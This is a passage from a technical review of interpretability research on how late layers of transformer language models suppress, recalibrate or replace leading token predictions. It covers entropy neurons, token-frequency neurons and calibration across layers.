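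With attention intact, the late feed-forward layers gave "Beijing" a lower logit and the remaining answers higher ones than with attention blocked. Attention to the earlier answer therefore makes these layers widen the gap between old and new answers, whichever baseline one uses. The experiment identifies the token, the type of sublayer and the condition under which it acts, but not the neurons responsible. It also doesn't show that "Beijing" was leading before those layers lowered its logit. Blocking attention in every layer also changes much else that the feed-forward layers receive.

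*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* describes "depletion neurons", which reduce the direction they detect. Across 12 models, later layers tend more towards depletion than earlier ones. A depletion neuron that detected a predicted token's output-matrix column could suppress that token much as head 10.7 does, but without needing the token to have occurred in the text. However, the weights alone don't show whether such neurons act on the leading token.

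No suppressing neuron in these studies is as well documented as head 10.7, perhaps partly because feed-forward suppression is harder to recognise. A head's attention weights show which earlier word it is responding to, but a neuron has no such record. McGrath and colleagues point out that feed-forward layers that erase a prediction may respond to the model's own computations, so researchers may find no clear pattern in the input that explains the erasure.

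Automatic circuit tracing could help, but it has to trace from the right quantity. *ADAG* (2026) traces circuits through individual feed-forward neurons by measuring each neuron's effect on the sum of the top few logits, and drops neurons whose effect is too small. A neuron that lowers the leading token's logit by 2 and raises the runner-up's by 2 has no effect on that sum, so the method would miss it. If the method traced from the difference between the two logits instead, the neuron would have an effect of 4.

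## Suppression that lowers confidence or corrects for word frequency

A late sublayer may lower the leading token's logit even when that token is the best available guess. If the stream ranks the candidates correctly but gives the first one too much probability, a sublayer that corrects this is suppressing the token without vetoing it. Several groups have found components near the end of the network that seem to do this. Some reduce the model's confidence in general, and others adjust for word frequency.

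### Why training can reward lowering the right answer

Pretraining lowers a model's average loss per token, called the cross-entropy. Suppose only two tokens, A and B, can come next, A follows in a fraction q of texts like the present one, and the model gives A the probability p. The expected loss is

```
L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)
```

The slope of this loss with respect to A's logit is p − q. Training therefore lowers A's logit whenever the model assigns A more probability than its actual frequency, and the loss is lowest when p equals q.

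Say the model gives A a probability of 0.9, but A is right only 60% of the time. A leads B by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20 logits. Lowering that lead by 1.79 leaves A ahead by 0.41, with a probability of 0.6. The losses, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), are:

| Actual next token | Share of texts | Loss at 0.9 | Loss at 0.6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.11 | 0.51 | +0.41 |
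| B | 40% | 2.30 | 0.92 | −1.39 |
| Average | | 0.98 | 0.67 | −0.31 |

A remains the top prediction in every text. The correction lowers the average loss by almost a third, but it makes the prediction worse in most texts because A is usually right. Such a correction will look purely harmful in an experiment that uses only prompts the model gets right.

By the same argument, cross-entropy also rewards a veto when some other token follows more often than the leading one. If A were right only 40% of the time, the loss would be lowest when A had a probability of 0.4, and B would have to overtake it.

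The model could make this correction in several ways. Lowering A's logit by 1.79, raising B's by 1.79 and shrinking both logits to 18% of their size all give the same probabilities. With more than two candidates, these methods have different effects, and researchers have found components that work in different ways.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect well-matched probabilities from base models, which have had only pretraining. Roughly, if a simple adjustment to the model's outputs would lower the loss, training should already have made it. The theory predicts that a base model's confidence in its answers will match its accuracy if the model can predict its own distribution of answers before it starts writing. The paper reports such a match in experiments across question-answering tasks, and finds that instruction tuning and chain-of-thought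 reasoning break it. The theory doesn't cover reinforcement learning, so it is a better guide to base models than to the chat models most people use. It also concerns only the final output, and a model could reach the right probabilities without any late layer correcting them.

### Neurons that act through the final normalisation

Entropy neurons are the best-understood components of this kind. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, so higher entropy means lower confidence. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that certain GPT-2 neurons regulate entropy, and Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out how these neurons do so in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*.

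Entropy neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small have unusually large output vectors but add nearly the same amount to every logit. Training penalises large weights, so these neurons are probably useful. The output matrix maps about a dozen of the stream's 768 directions to almost zero, so they have almost no effect on any logit, and entropy neurons write almost entirely along these directions. Their output lengthens the stream, so the final normalisation divides by a larger number and all the logit differences shrink together.

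For example, suppose a neuron adds a vector three-quarters as long as the stream and at right angles to it, making the stream 1.25 times as long. If two tokens share all the probability, a lead of 2.20 logits falls to 1.76, and the leader's probability drops from 90% to 85%. The tokens stay in the same order unless a final bias changes it.

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed over 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the measurement with the normalisation scale held fixed, which leaves only the neuron's direct effect. The two results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons, and for some of those the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Direct logit attribution also holds the scale fixed,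 so it would largely miss these neurons' effects.

Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. In LLaMA2 7B, ablating them changed the entropy but rarely the top prediction, so they are a clear case of suppression without a veto. They can't explain the original composition cases, because Geva and colleagues found those in the Wikipedia model, which has no final normalisation. A neuron there can lower confidence only by changing the logits themselves.

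The effect on individual predictions is much as in the two-token example. Stolfo and colleagues capped the activation of one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 small at its average. They found that the neuron had slightly raised the loss where the model was right and prevented very large losses where it was confidently wrong. In one text, the model wrongly gave "otherapy" a high probability after "Mes", and the neuron's high activation reduced the loss.

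This comparison shows where the neuron's activity helps and where it hurts. We can't tell from the larger ablation experiment whether the neurons help on average, because it averages the absolute change in loss. A neuron that helped and hurt equally would score as high as one that only helped.

The same neuron is also active when the model is right to be confident. Stolfo and colleagues took 100 passages of 100 tokens each and repeated each passage twice in a row. In the second copy, GPT-2 small can predict the next token by looking up what followed the current one in the first copy, which attention heads called induction heads do. Capping the neuron at its average activation from the first copy reduced the entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model much less certain. Disabling the main induction heads lowered the neuron's activation nearly to its level in the first copy.

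In these artificial texts the repetition never breaks off, so lowering confidence in a correct copy can only raise the loss. In ordinary text, a repeated phrase often continues differently the second time. A neuron that lowers confidence during copying could therefore help on average, even though it does harm wherever the copy is right.

### Neurons that follow word frequency

A model can also hedge by shifting its predictions toward the word frequencies of its training text. Pythia 410M's predictions tend to be closer to those frequencies when it is less certain. Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons that control the distance between the two and named them token-frequency neurons.

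Their reference direction is a list with one number for each token, the logarithm of its frequency minus the average over the vocabulary. If a neuron adds c times this list to the logits, it changes the probability of token w from p(w) to

```
p(w) × f(w)^c / Z
```

where f(w) is the token's frequency and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. A positive c favours common tokens and a negative c favours rare ones. With c = −0.1, a token that is 1,000 times as common as another has its odds against that token halved. If "the" had 50% and "mammal" 30%, "mammal" would move ahead.

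Unlike entropy neurons, these neurons can remove a token from first place. But the adjustment depends on the token's frequency, so "the" would lose just as much relative to "mammal" if it were in third place. By the earlier definition, this isn't suppression directed at the leading token.

Stolfo and colleagues ablated neurons in the last layer of Pythia 410M and measured the change in loss, with and without holding the logits' component along the frequency direction fixed. For the five neurons they selected, fixing that component removed much of ablation's effect on loss. They also found such neurons in GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B.

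When the activation of one of the five increases, the model's output moves towards the word-frequency distribution, even though the neuron suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than they occur, so suppressing them brings its output closer to the true frequencies. The neuron also lowers confidence, which raises the loss on correct predictions. Its preference for rare tokens resembles that of the "saturation vectors" in the upper layers of the models that Geva and colleagues studied, though nobody appears to have checked whether they are the same kind of neuron.

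### Replacing common words guessed early

Word frequency could also make the top prediction change between unrelated words in a simpler way. Using the tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues found that the top-ranked tokens in early layers were mostly very common ones, and that 60% to 80% of the early guesses later changed. They attribute these guesses to a lack of context, and the share that changes falls with depth as the model gathers more context.

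The common guesses could be an artefact of the lens, because tokens like "the" appear very often in its training data. To check, Gupta and colleagues trained a new lens for Pythia-6.9B with the influence of "the" reduced by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers.

Replacing "the" with "mammal" would count as a change to an unrelated word, but it wouldn't require suppressing "the", because later layers could raise "mammal" as they take in the context. So we would expect many unrelated changes in the lower and middle layers even if no layer ever rejected a candidate.

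Word frequency explains less about the 66 distant changes in the hand check, which all come from the last layer. By then the model has replaced most of its early guesses. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, when the final prediction is a determiner such as "the", it first becomes the top prediction around layer 5, on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives do so closer to layer 20. The published example of a change from "people" to "same" also doesn't look like the replacement of a function word. Counting how many of the 66 replaced predictions were among the 100 most common words would show how much of the result frequency explains.

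Gupta and colleagues' results on questions with fixed options are more relevant to late changes. In the first half of the network, the valid options, such as the letters A to D, rise to the top ranks. In the second half, the model chooses among them, and on one set of exam questions, Pythia-6.9B's top-ranked letter kept changing. To confirm the two phases without a lens, the researchers copied the stream from a sentiment question into an exam question. The model still answered with a letter when they copied it at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a late layer.

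This supports half of the veto conjecture, at least for such questions, since the token that takes over late was already a strong candidate. It doesn't support the other half, because the researchers track ranks after whole layers, and ranks can't show whether the new top token's score rose or the old one's fell, or which sublayer was responsible.

### Factual answers in the last layer

In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) describe a drop in GPT-2 small's confidence in correct answers. They combined 15 countries with 15 templates such as "As we all know, the capital of X is" and used the logit lens to track the capital's probability across layers. This probability overtakes that of the country's name in the second-to-last layer, then falls sharply in the last layer.

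Lv and colleagues point out that Merullo and colleagues overlooked this drop because they measured ranks, which don't show a fall in probability. When a prompt begins with one or two other countries and their capitals, the probability still falls, but by less.

According to Lv and colleagues, both sublayers of the last layer contribute. Most of the attention heads attend to the first token of the prompt, where they pick up vectors that favour common tokens such as "and" and "the". The feed-forward sublayer then moves the stream towards an "average" token, the mean of the columns of E weighted by word frequency.

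To examine the feed-forward contribution y, they approximated it as a weighted sum of the stream entering the layer, h, and the outputs of the layer's heads, plus a constant vector:

```
y ≈ b + w_1 a_1 + ... + w_12 a_12 + w_r h
```

The vector b is the same for every prompt in the task. In GPT-2 small, its cosine with the average token is 0.933. For the medium and large models, Lv and colleagues looked at b only within the plane that contains the average token and the capital's column of E. Within that plane, b's cosine with the direction from the capital to the average token is 0.976 in the medium model and 0.661 in the large one. The 0.661 is weak evidence, because a random direction in a plane would match at least as well 27% of the time. Lv and colleagues call the corresponding cosine in GPT-2 small "relatively small".

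The removal test is more convincing. Lv and colleagues made the last layer's heads attend only to the current position and then also subtracted b from the stream. The capital's average probability at each point appears to have been:

| | After the last attention sublayer | After the last feed-forward sublayer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 13.4% | 5.5% |
| Heads restricted | 31.7% | 15.5% |
| Heads restricted and b subtracted | 31.7% | 25.9% |

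So the final feed-forward sublayer does lower the probability of the right answer here, but it may not be responding to overconfidence. In the first two rows, it lowers the log-odds of the capital by nearly the same amount, 0.97 and 0.93, although the capital starts with more than twice the probability in the second row. The comparison is rough because these are log-odds of average probabilities. A fixed correction would produce this pattern, and subtracting one constant vector reverses much of the decrease.

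An answer with a probability of 13% can still be overconfident, because a true answer isn't always the most likely next token. After "the capital of France is", a web page might well continue with "not", "a" or "located", and GPT-2 small often prefers such words when the prompt gives no examples. The suppression could therefore bring the capital's probability closer to its actual frequency in training text while making the model worse at answering the question. Lv and colleagues did not measure the loss on ordinary text with the suppression removed, so they show that it harms factual answers, but its average benefit remains a hypothesis. They call their account of the last feed-forward layer "anecdotal" because they could test the link to word frequency only in GPT-2.

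They report a similar late drop in OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B. In the last layer of Llama-2-7B, the attention heads raise the capital's score and only the feed-forward sublayer lowers it. This resembles the late feed-forward opposition that McGrath and colleagues found in a Chinchilla model of the same size. Llama-2-7B's final probability for the capital is 29.1%, compared with 76.6% in the chat version. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning may weaken the correction. It may also simply teach the model to answer a question about a capital with a name, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

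One case in OPT-1.3B looks more like the replacement of a wrong candidate. For a prompt about the capital of England, the constant part of a feed-forward contribution in layer 20 points from "England" towards "not", with a cosine of 0.778 in the plane of those two tokens. Its cosine with the direction from "England" to "London" is only 0.1. Favouring "not" over "England" would help an unrelated word replace a wrong answer, but this doesn't show that "England" lost first place.

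### Confidence after the answers have settled

Some of the correction may take place over several layers. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, applied the logit lens to every layer of Phi-2, a 32-layer model, while it answered multiple-choice exam questions. They measured accuracy and calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy. To score calibration, they sorted the answers into bins by confidence and computed

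```
calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in bin)
                    × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|
```

If every answer had a confidence of 90% and only 60% were right, the error would be 0.3.

Accuracy stays near the 25% expected from guessing until about layer 22 and levels off by layer 26. The calibration error keeps rising until about layer 28 and then falls until the last layer, 31. The model thus becomes overconfident after its accuracy has settled, and the final layers reduce this overconfidence. Joshi and colleagues found similar trends in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

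Joshi and colleagues averaged the directions in which Phi-2's residual stream moves over the last three layers. Adding a small amount of this average direction to the stream reduced the calibration error without lowering accuracy. A direction computed from humanities questions also worked on other subjects and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The average direction doesn't lie mainly in the directions that entropy neurons use, so Phi-2 probably has another way of lowering confidence. Removing the weakest 5% to 15% of the output matrix's directions hardly changed accuracy, and the calibration error rose in some layers and fell in others.

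Some of the apparent overconfidence at layer 28 may come from errors in the logit lens. The direction that helped in Phi-2 did not work in Mistral or Llama-2. On reasoning questions, where accuracy rises more gradually, the researchers found it harder to separate the correction from improvements in the answers. A low calibration error also doesn't guarantee a low loss. A model that gave every option 25% on four-option questions would have a perfect calibration score, even though its predictions would give no information about which answer is correct.

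*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* used the tuned lens to compare certain and uncertain predictions on 12 datasets and five models. The final token's probability followed largely the same path through the layers in both cases. Like the log-odds from GPT-2 small, this result is more consistent with a correction that late layers apply routinely than with one they apply only to doubtful answers. However, the tuned lens may hide part of a regular late correction, just as it may hide vetoes.

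### When late layers lose a correct answer

Late changes can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models prompts containing several solved examples, with answers that were either all correct or deliberately wrong, and read predictions from the intermediate layers. Early layers behaved similarly in both conditions. The two conditions diverged at a "critical layer", after which accuracy fell from layer to layer when the examples were wrong. Certain late attention heads copied false information from the examples, and ablating these heads reduced the drop in accuracy.

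This clearly does harm on these prompts, but it may not be a failure in terms of the training loss. A text that has just had several wrong answers is likely to have another, so copying the pattern could raise the probability the model assigns to the actual next token. The heads are also part of attention, and they promote the false answer, which is closer to an override than to a veto.

Two studies from 2026, Venkatesh's word-counting test and *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, find that late layers can lose a correct answer even when the prompt contains no false examples. Both use tasks on which the models fail, so their results don't show how often this happens in general. The accuracy curve for Phi-2 gives a rough indication, since it is nearly flat over the last five layers. Any correct answers those layers lose must be nearly matched by wrong answers they correct.
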